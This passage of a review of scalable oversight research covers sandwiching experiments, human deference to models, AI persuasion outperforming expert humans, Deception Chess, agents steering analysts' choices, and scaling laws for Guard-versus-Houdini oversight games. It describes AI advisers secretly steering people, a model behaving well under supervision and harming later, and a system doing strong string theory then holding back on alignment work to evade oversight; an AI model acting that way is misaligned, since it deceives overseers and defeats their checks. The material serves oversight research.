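Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found a pattern that fits badly with careful cross-examination. Participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best on questions where they hadn't spoken to the model, and worse where they had cleared the conversation at least once. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

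Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from a simple rule of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

An invented example shows how well this rule can work. Suppose a person answers 100 questions with four options each. She knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60, getting 15 right, so she scores 55 alone. The model is right 60 per cent of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she follows the rule, she gets her 40 right and the model gets 36 of the other 60 right, for a score of 76. That is 16 points above the model's score and 21 above her own, and it is close to the real result on the exam questions. But she never examined anything the model told her, and she accepted all 24 of its mistakes on the questions where she needed help.

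If *k* is the share of questions she knows and *a* is the model's accuracy on those questions, the gain over the model is

*k*(1 − *a*)

or 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in this example. The model's accuracy on the questions she doesn't know makes no difference to the gain, although those are the questions on which she needs a method of oversight. The gain depends entirely on the person knowing things that the model doesn't. If the model scores 60 overall but gets 32 of her 40 questions right, the gain drops to 8 points.

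If the model instead knows everything she knows, it gets all 40 of the questions she can answer right, plus 50 of the others, and scores 90. If she follows the rule, she also scores 90, because she accepts all ten of its mistakes. If she is wrong about two of the answers she thinks she knows, the pair scores 88, which is worse than the model alone. If the model lied on every question she couldn't answer, the pair would score 40, and she would have no more reason for suspicion than before.

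The transcripts don't prove that participants followed this rule. People probably send more messages about harder questions, and get more of those questions wrong whatever they do. Some of the statistical results are barely significant. But the invented example shows that a ten-point gain over the model isn't, by itself, evidence that anyone oversaw it.

The rule can't explain the result on the stories, because participants who hadn't read a story had no answers of their own. In those transcripts, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy. The gain on the stories is therefore more plausibly a result of oversight, since participants could check quotations against the text. As in the debates about hidden stories, they had to find the evidence but could understand it once they had it.

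### Deference on harder questions

To see whether novices could do more than defer, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few novices could answer. The questions, each with two options, covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes the preliminary experiment in detail.

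They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions and access to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. The instructions included the cross-examination techniques that Bowman's participants had found helpful. Before questioning the model, half of the participants also read an argument it had written for each option.

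Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before they talked to the model and 71 per cent afterwards. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. In 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, the participant ended up with the right one. In 20 of those 72, the model had simply given the right answer during the conversation, but in 40 the participant had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. But the overall score implies that participants also gave wrong answers to about 100 questions that the model had got right.

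The paired arguments made little difference overall. Participants who read them scored 73 per cent, and those who didn't scored 69. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, but the team hadn't planned that analysis in advance. Participants who read the arguments also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so the arguments may have made them warier of the model without making them much better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

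The main experiment gave people more time. The team hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The team told them that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the freelancers also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer.

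Participants who received the suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 74 per cent, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39 per cent of those suggestions were likely to lead a novice towards the right answer. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant who could not settle a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

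Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes, but some of the increase in confidence may have been reasonable. Suppose that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30 per cent of wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, for 10 per cent of right ones. Someone who starts at 75 per cent confidence and finds no contradiction should then be 79 per cent confident. They will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer without reasoning badly. The comparison with GPT-4 is more damaging, because it shows that researching each question for 20 minutes did no better than believing every answer.

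In *open consultancy*, the model argues for whichever answer it thinks is right, so a judge who always agrees with it scores as well as the model does. Always agreeing is therefore a harder baseline to beat than in ordinary consultancy, where it is no better than tossing a coin. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. But they tested only simple protocols and didn't try a debate of several rounds.

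### Whether the novice found the flaw

A novice can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, by objecting to a step that was actually fine, and the verdict still counts as a success under an ordinary answer key. A novice who rejected half of all proofs in this way, good and bad, would appear to catch half of the bad ones.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets that let researchers check a judge's reason too. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Each contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with the place or nature of the error. The judge first decides whether a solution is flawed and then says what is wrong with it. When the team tested language models as judges, a Claude model decided whether the error each judge named was the one the expert had found.

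One set of programming problems addresses verdicts that are right only by luck. Its arguments are right about whether a program works but don't identify the actual fault. A judge has to explain what is wrong with such an argument, so agreeing with its conclusion isn't enough.

Data of this kind could help separate the competing explanations of Anthropic's exam result, because a participant who used only the rule of answering or deferring would have no basis for saying where the model's reasoning had failed. However, experts still have to locate the error before anyone can use it to score a novice, and for some tasks that is already difficult.

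### Questions that only specialists could answer

If novices already know some of the answers, researchers can mistake that knowledge for successful oversight, so they want questions on which novices score close to chance and experts score well above it. The best-known set is GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", which has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and GPQA's makers then gave them to other people to measure the gap between novices and experts.

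*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results.

That paper reports that experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent excluding questions they later identified as flawed. Skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent, despite spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted access to the web. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent.

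Researchers most often use a subset called GPQA Diamond, which keeps 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. This selection makes the answer key more reliable, but it also makes the gap between experts and non-experts look wider than it is. The two checkers have perfect scores only because of the selection, and a third expert would probably miss some of the questions.

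When GPQA appeared, GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on the Diamond subset, well below the experts. That gap had closed by 1 September 2026, when Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page of test results, listed the best model at 95.45 per cent and two others within a point of it. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores can hardly rise further.

The gap between unaided novices and unaided experts is presumably unchanged, but the best model's score no longer falls between theirs. It misses about nine of the 198 questions, so a novice who accepts all its answers scores 95 per cent, and a perfect protocol could add only five points. With so few questions, the margin of error is about three points, so an experiment could easily fail to detect the benefit of a protocol that caught half of the errors. Some of the nine apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. To find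 out, researchers would need someone more reliable than the experts who wrote and checked the questions.

Experts have lost their lead on other tests too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared experts with novices who had help from language models. On a virology test, the novices scored 27.7 per cent and the experts 22.2. The best model working alone usually did better than the assisted novices. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, models alone scored 60.5 per cent and assisted novices 42.2, so the novices failed to use much of what the models could offer. Assisted novices did better than the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, scoring 27.8 per cent against 21.1. People can still improve on the models' performance on some tasks, though the scores don't show whether they did so by catching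 errors or by knowing different things.

Researchers can go back to an older model that outperforms novices but not experts, but they then learn about supervising a system that nobody uses any more. They can also keep a strong model and assign it wrong answers to defend, as in consultancy and debate, since they can still use the answer key to identify wrong answers.

Cotra expected models to surpass experts eventually and suggested ways to test supervision when that happened. Researchers could use hindsight, comparing a stock-picking model trained on analysts' judgements with one trained on how the shares performed over the following year. They could also give professional analysts and ordinary people the same AI tools and see whether the two groups trained similar models. If the tools worked, expertise should hardly matter. But the groups would also train similar models if both deferred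 to the same AI, so the similarity would prove little unless researchers could rule that out.

### From novices and experts to experts and machines

Even a perfect sandwiching result would show only that a method lets novices supervise a model as well as experts can. Extending this result to superhuman AI relies on the analogy that the same method should also let experts supervise a model that is better than they are.

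Suppose the same tools let novices match experts in several subjects, for people at several levels of ability, and no expert knowledge went into the tools. Cotra saw no particular reason why they should then fail once a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. The argument offers much less assurance about a system far beyond the best humans, and neither Bowman's nor Recchia's experiments tested the range of subjects and ability levels it requires. A series of experiments with school leavers, graduates and doctoral students as supervisors would at least show whether a method weakens as the gap between supervisor and model widens.

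In comments on a draft of the proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that several things could change along with the gap. In the experiment, the model may be too weak to understand human psychology in detail, so it can't exploit the supervisors' weaknesses. Training may have pushed it only gently towards answers that people approve of. It may meet the same kinds of situation in testing as in training, whereas a powerful AI system would change the world it operates in. A method could depend on any of these conditions without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list such conditions and not announce that they had solved the problem.

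Yudkowsky nevertheless saw a use for the design. If a model can fool novices but not yet experts, the experts can tell whether a method has stopped it from fooling novices, as long as researchers don't try too many methods or use too capable a model. But he had more hope for research that examines a model's internals to find what information it holds than for research that studies only its inputs and outputs.

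Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, worried that researchers who set out to build a good medical adviser would spend most of their time on engineering unrelated to supervision. Hubinger preferred that they work directly on getting GPT-3 to answer honestly. Cotra replied that a campaign for honesty would focus people on errors that humans can already spot, rather than on cases where the model knows more than they do. Hubinger found this persuasive but still expected a lot of wasted engineering.

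Cotra conceded more about deliberate deception. A model might behave well while supervised and cause harm once it is free to, and it isn't clear that a test of health advice or translation would reveal this. Cotra was unsure how much the early work would help, but expected smaller and less dangerous versions of such behaviour to appear first, where researchers could study them. Cotra also thought that a significant part of the risk came from more ordinary failures of supervision. Anthropic's experiment is relevant only to those failures, because its model made mistakes but wasn't assigned to mislead anyone.

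Other readers doubted that sandwiching would succeed even between humans. One saw an 80 per cent chance that no method would work across subjects without a major conceptual advance, and gave the example of business owners who hire lawyers. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but in that reader's experience they seldom do as well together as an owner who is also a lawyer. People have had this problem for centuries and have strong incentives to solve it. Another reader replied that the owner could study the relevant law for a year. That is too much work for a single contract, but AI assistance might one day supply the equivalent of a year's thought with little effort.

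Moral questions pose a different difficulty, because sandwiching assumes that when experts and novices disagree, the experts are right. If most of the novices oppose abortion and most of the experts support access to it, a method that makes the novices' model agree with the experts hasn't corrected an error. The design therefore suits medicine or programming better than questions of value, on which people may also want AI systems to follow human judgement.

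Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contributed the idea for a closer analogy. Researchers often can't say how ignorant a novice should be to represent an expert facing a superhuman system. They can avoid the question by keeping the supervisors' level of knowledge the same and changing the field. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to do research on AI alignment, a young field in which even the specialists know little. The developer would remove string theory from the training data and ask the system to do string theory instead, supervised by people who know about as much string theory as alignment researchers know about alignment. Physicists have worked on string theory for decades, so the developer can use the withheld literature to judge the system's research.

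This test uses the developer's most powerful model and the supervision method the developer plans to use, which removes much of the guesswork from the comparison. It can't run for as long as the real deployment, so it might miss rare failures. A capable system may also realize it is being tested. If the system were trying to escape effective supervision, it could do excellent string theory to make a weak method look sound, then hold back when given alignment work.

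## Whether people can argue as persuasively as current AI

In 2023, student debaters in Michael and colleagues' study fooled judges more often than GPT-4 did. Newer models have since outperformed champion debaters and professional fundraisers in tests of political persuasion.

If people are now less persuasive than AI models, experiments that use them as stand-ins may make a protocol look safer than it is. The size of this error depends on what makes the models persuasive and on whether skill at changing opinions carries over to misleading a judge about facts.

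### One honest adviser and two liars

Chess suits a small experiment on skill gaps because players' ratings measure the gap. In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) describes a game in which a weak player, Alex, took advice from three stronger players. Zane was honest, and the other two wanted Alex to lose. Alex didn't know which adviser was honest.

On the US Chess Federation's scale, Alex was very roughly an 800 to 900 player and the advisers were 1500 to 1600. Their opponent was a chess program that Zane put at 1200 to 1300. Ratings of this kind, called Elo ratings, translate into an expected score:

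1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where *d* is the number of points by which the opponent is stronger. Taking the middle of each range, Alex could expect to score about 9 per cent against the program without help, and an adviser about 85 per cent.

The four discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours, and Alex won. But Alex then thought there was a 70 per cent chance that Aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser. Alex had judged the moves and mostly ignored whom to trust, played safe when a suggestion looked risky, and found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. An oversight protocol likewise needs the judge to reach the right answer, whether or not they can say who lied.

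Alex could still have lost the game by trusting the wrong adviser. Aphyer had planned to win Alex's trust with honest advice and then betray him, and thought that 15 more moves would probably have been enough for this to work. Alex was also lucky at move 21, when Aphyer talked him out of a queen move that all three advisers thought was good. Aphyer invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, but computer analysis later showed that it could have been.

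Zane called the win a hopeful sign but doubted that it would generalise. The skill gap was smaller and the session shorter than planned. A hostile AI system probably wouldn't rescue its victim by accident. The liars had also spent half the game suggesting good moves. An AI system might have many more chances to deceive people, and one success could be enough. Alex also thought the result probably wouldn't hold for a larger skill gap.

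Zane organised only one more game, in which a newcomer to chess took advice from players rated around 1900 on a chess website. The newcomer lost after making a capture that the honest adviser had called a horrible blunder. The newcomer was short of time and had misread chess notation, so the wider skill gap may not explain the loss.

### Champion debaters and canvassers against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared people with AI on a much larger scale. They ran four preregistered experiments with a total of 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people recruited online.

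In the first three experiments, a persuader argued for an assigned position on one of ten British policy questions. The other person rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

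The human persuaders came from several groups:

- 132 laypeople recruited online.
- 87 laypeople selected through a four-round persuasion tournament.
- 56 elite debaters, who had competed at world championship level.
- 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who typically had about 10,000 such conversations behind them.

The experts had a financial incentive to do well and time to prepare. They could win bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. The debaters researched their issues in advance and held about five practice conversations each. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead.

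AI was more persuasive than every human group. In the first two experiments, it moved people 13.9 points on average compared with the control group, 6.0 points more than the elite debaters did. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved people 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than AI did.

Picking the best people wouldn't have helped much. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points between persuaders within a group, and they couldn't detect any difference among the elite debaters. With that standard deviation, the best of 56 debaters would be about 1.6 points above the average, still more than four points behind AI. So for this kind of persuasion, reporting the best liar's results as well as the average makes the test only slightly harder.

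For the second experiment, 43 elite debaters received a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They still fell 4.1 points short of the AI.

The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 human fundraisers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased it by 21.3 pence.

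Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This fading does little to protect oversight, because a judge gives a verdict at the end of the conversation, and training would reward the AI for that verdict even if the judge later changed their mind.

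### An AI held to human speed

The second experiment also included an AI that had to write as slowly and as briefly as a person. The researchers delayed its messages to match the debaters' pace and asked it for messages of about 51 words. The models followed this instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day using

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

where *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If the model had averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent, for example, the next request would be for 45.

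| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters (first experiment) | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI. Debaters without coaching probably wouldn't have, though their figure comes from a separate experiment.

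Hackenburg and colleagues think AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without restrictions and about 12 with them. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. After controlling for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and people.

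This explanation is plausible but not certain. The restrictions changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The number of claims is only correlated with persuasion, and the researchers don't know whether each claim helps a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one will appeal to the listener, or whether a long list looks like a strong case.

If the explanation is right, human players are better stand-ins under rules that limit everyone's output. OpenAI's debates and the student debates already capped the length of each turn, and the students' judges saw both speeches at once, so writing quickly gave no advantage. An AI system playing under the same rules would lose much of its advantage over the champions.

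Tight limits make a protocol easier to test with people but less useful. In OpenAI's debates, the limits helped liars exploit undefined terms. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote also had around 30 claims each, far more than the 12 that the restricted AI made in a whole conversation. And if developers later drop the limits so that AI debaters can make longer arguments, the tests with people will be weak evidence of how judges cope with a very large number of claims.

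Experimenters could instead lift some of the limits on people. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and their human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. They acknowledge that people might be faster if they could paste in prepared answers. A team of debaters with a library of prepared passages could get closer to 294 words per message, and would be a better test of a protocol that allows long speeches.

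An AI limited to short messages can still search extensively for the right words. Khan and colleagues' AI debaters already used the best of 16 drafts. A system could write thousands of drafts of a 55-word message within the 92 seconds, or learn from millions of judgements which short messages work. The restricted AI did none of this, so its tie with the coached debaters doesn't show that people could match a system that did.

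*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg et al., 2026) found another near-tie in a formal setting. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that Meta released in 2024, took part in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each against 20 experienced debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing the debaters' identities. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and came sixth among the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the human debaters for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

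With 100 debates, the margin of error on the win rate is about ten points either way, and each person's ranking is based on only about five debates. The tie is consistent with the idea that formal turns reduce AI's advantage, since replying quickly doesn't help when raters assess a finished debate. But the model was also weaker than those that beat the champions, which could explain the tie just as well.

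### Changing opinions and misleading about facts

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards an assigned opinion. Their policy questions had no answer key, so moving someone 14 points didn't mean that anyone had made a mistake. In an oversight experiment, the liar has to make a judge prefer a wrong answer to a right one, and the judge may have evidence that rules out the wrong answer. Someone who is excellent at changing policy opinions could therefore be poor at this task.

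Participants in the experiments seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A judge who cannot check claims would probably be in the same position.

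Experiments in which one answer was right provide more direct evidence. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* reports a live quiz in which a persuader tried to steer the player towards a right or a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than paid human persuaders in both cases. A retitled version of the paper, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), adds a second model, DeepSeek v3, and reaches a more cautious conclusion. The advantage depended on the model and on whether it was arguing for the truth, and it shrank as people had more conversations.

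*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Paid human advisers also influenced people's choices, but significantly less. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome didn't weaken its influence.

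People may not notice that an adviser has misled them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. In the financial scenarios, these advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79 to 87 per cent of participants called them helpful. The experiment had no human advisers, so it can't show whether a person would have been as persuasive.

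On questions of fact, recent models can also be better than paid humans at misleading people. These experiments gave the model no opponent, so they resemble consultancy, and they suggest that tests of consultancy with human players now underestimate the danger. The evidence is less clear for debate, because the honest side also becomes more persuasive, which made judges more accurate in Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden stories.

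However, experimenters can't safely mix human and AI players. If an AI liar makes 37 claims and an honest human opponent has time to answer only 12, the judge is left with 25 unchallenged claims, and the result reflects how fast the honest player types.

### Analysts who followed a coin flip

The participants in these experiments were mostly laypeople, and experts might be harder to sway. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. The paper behind it, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption with 50 professional analysts.

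Each analyst spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to assess whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. The work involved four choices of method and a final recommendation. For example, analysts could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost, and could weight farms equally or by production (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options). Both options were defensible every time. A coin flip, which the analysts didn't know about, decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

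They chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the decisions about method, where 50 per cent would mean no influence. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But the coin flips that set the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices had a large indirect effect on the recommendation. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

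The figure of 86 per cent overstates how often the agent changed anyone's mind. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent gave its view first in 77 per cent of decisions, when many analysts probably had no opinion yet. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A better measure of persuasion is how often analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed, which was still high at 60 per cent.

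The trial had no human advisers, and a human colleague who spoke first and sounded competent might have swayed the analysts just as much. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the long-known tendency to stay close to the first suggestion. Researchers could test this by having a statistician play the agent with the same preferences, assigned by coin flip. If the statistician had less influence, the difference would show how much using a human stand-in understates the agent's influence in this kind of work.

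Most of the oversight experiments described so far would also not detect this influence, because they count wrong answers and neither option here was wrong. The analysts' own accounts wouldn't have revealed it either. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

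The trial has clear limits. It used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take a side, although agents have preferences even without such instructions. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned preference made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs.

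Expertise may protect people better when there are errors to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less of it.

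### From small gaps to large ones

Since people can't imitate the largest gaps in ability, researchers might measure several smaller ones and extend the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with AI models in place of people. In each of four games, a "Guard" tried to catch or stop a "Houdini". The researchers had models of different abilities play each other and used the results to give each model a chess-style Elo rating for each role. They plotted these ratings against a measure of general ability, taken from a website where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer.

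They expected a model's ability to affect its skill in the same way in any game. Below some level of ability, a model can't play at all, so extra ability makes no difference. Above that level, its skill rises in a straight line as its ability increases, until it plays as well as the game allows. More ability then makes no difference, just as it wouldn't help a perfect player of noughts and crosses.

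| Game | Guard, as its ability rises | Houdini, as its ability rises | Predicted success of oversight at a 400-point gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia: villagers look for a hidden killer | Improves, and faster than the Houdini | Improves | 13.5 |
| Debate: a judge picks the right side | Improves | Stays about the same | 51.7 |
| Backdoor code: a reviewer looks for hidden sabotage | Improves only slightly | Improves steeply | 10.0 |
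| Wargame: a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping | Improves | Stays about the same | 9.4 |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is almost no better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin succeeds half the time. It is by far the highest rate of any of the games, but random play almost never wins the others.

The predictions also assume that developers may cross the gap in stages. A trusted model supervises one slightly more capable, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose that both roles improve at the same rate and that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. If the Guard supervises a Houdini 400 points more capable in one step, the two are evenly matched and oversight succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per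 cent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chance that all succeed falls to 52 per cent because there are more chances to fail.

Experimenters could fit the same kind of line to human players, using pairs of players and judges at different distances in skill. But small errors in the slope would produce much larger errors in predictions for wide gaps. In a protocol where judge and liar are evenly matched at equal ability, each extra point of general ability might give the liar a full point of skill at deception, or only half a point. If the liar were 50 points ahead in general ability, the judge would win 43 per cent of the time in the first case and 46 per cent in the second. Even 500 games would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, too wide to tell the cases apart. If the liar were 1,000 points ahead, the judge would win 0.3 per cent of the time in the first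 case and 5 per cent in the second.

The line may also bend outside the measured range. Engels and colleagues assumed for their predictions that no model reaches the upper plateau. Experiments within the human range can't show where either plateau begins for a superhuman player, or whether such a player would find a new kind of strategy that makes the slope steeper. Engels and colleagues used models told to deceive as their Houdinis, and they suggest that models trained to deceive over time would be a more realistic test.

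A win rate that rises with capability doesn't always reflect better deception. In the code game, more capable Houdinis won more often because their sabotaged programs were more likely to work. Among working programs, the more capable models were no better at hiding the sabotage. Similarly, a better-qualified human liar might win more debates by understanding the question, without being any better at deceiving the judge.

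Researchers would also have to measure differences in the abilities that give AI its advantage. An experiment that moves from students to professors varies how much the players know and how well they reason. But professors can't write 294 words in under a second, and evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that AI's advantage over the champions came from this kind of output. A trend measured across levels of human expertise could therefore be accurate and still miss much of the difference between the best human player and an AI system.

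## Assigned motives, permitted lies and planted errors

Human players also differ from AI systems in why they mislead a judge. In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenters told the player which answer to defend and gave permission to lie. They usually also told the judge to expect a liar. An AI system that misled its supervisors in earnest would probably have acquired that tendency in training, and nobody would have warned the supervisors.

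### The dispute over role-play

In the 1960s, social psychologists regularly deceived the people they studied. Critics thought this was unethical and proposed telling participants the truth about the situation, then asking them to act as if it were real. *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience* (Geller, 1975) reviews the dispute that followed over whether people who role-play a situation behave like people who are really in it.

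J. L. Freedman objected in 1969 that role-play would take psychology back to "prescientific days when intuition and consensus took the place of data". In 1972 Arthur Miller reviewed the early studies and judged the method's prospects very poor. He also warned that role players and deceived participants could produce the same results for different reasons.

Supporters replied that Freedman had attacked a weak version of the method, in which people sit in a classroom and guess what others would do. They wanted participants to act the situation out, with props and other players. Freedman had admitted knowing of no study that did this.

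The early results were mixed. In a 1970 experiment by Willis and Willis, role players conformed more to people who seemed more competent, as deceived participants did, but they didn't reproduce a subtler effect the researchers had predicted. A later study did reproduce it. Holmes and Bennett found in 1974 that role players reported the anxiety the situation called for but showed no physical signs of it.

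Geller tested the acted-out version on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram's experimenter told participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. Geller used Milgram's original equipment to repeat three versions of the experiment with 91 men, who knew from the start that they were role-playing and that the shocks weren't real. Two judges then watched videotapes and rated how involved each man was in his role.

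| Situation | Milgram's deceived participants (% who gave the maximum shock) | All role players | Most involved third | Least involved third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 65 | 52 | 50 | 70 |
| Experimenter out of the room | 22.5 | 33 | 22 | 56 |
| Learner has agreed to take part only on certain terms | 40 | 50 | 40 | 70 |

None of the differences between all role players and Milgram's participants is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the two groups behave alike. The 13-point difference in the first situation has a margin of error of about 23 points. The close match for the most involved men is based on groups of nine or ten. The middle third, at 30 per cent in the first situation, doesn't fit a neat trend.

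In every situation, the least involved men gave the maximum shock more often than the most involved men, probably because they stayed aware that nobody was suffering. Of the 19 least involved men who gave it, 12 said they wouldn't have acted at all the same if they had believed the shocks were real. Someone who looked only at which switches these men pressed would have thought they were being obedient, when they were indifferent to what they saw as a game.

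Role-play can also err in the opposite direction. Sakai (2012), in *Effectiveness of a Typical-Person Heuristic for the Prediction of Conformity Behavior*, used a test in which a participant judges the length of lines after several other people have given the same wrong answer. In an earlier Japanese experiment, real participants had gone along with the group on 38.2 per cent of the critical trials. Sakai showed students a video of the situation, explained the trick and asked them to answer as if they were taking part. The students went along only 12.7 per cent of the time. Sakai suggests they may not have wanted to look like conformists.

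Another group, asked to predict the answers of a typical student at their university, gave the wrong answer 38.2 per cent of the time, exactly matching the real average. But their predictions varied too little, with a standard deviation of 2.8 errors per person, compared with 4.2 among real participants. Predictions that get the average right can therefore miss the people who behave most unusually, whose behaviour should worry an overseer most.

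Movahedi (1977), in *Role Playing*, argued that what matters is whether an experiment creates the conditions its theory is about, and that both sides of the debate over role-play were arguing about the wrong thing. Supporters praised role-play's realism and involvement, but people can sweat and tremble for reasons unrelated to the theory under test. Movahedi's example was Don Mixon's role-played version of Milgram's experiment, in which six of ten men acted out giving the maximum shock on a paper diagram of the machine. Nobody could tell whether they were obeying authority or just acting.

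Experiments with human players pass Movahedi's test for some questions and fail it for others. Experimenters can test whether a certain false argument fools a judge, because it doesn't matter why the player made the argument. But whether an AI system would choose to deceive depends on the motives training has given it, and an instruction to lie can't supply those. Mixon showed how much an instruction can determine by asking people to predict the outcome of the obedience experiment. He obtained levels of obedience from zero to 90 per cent by changing how he described it.

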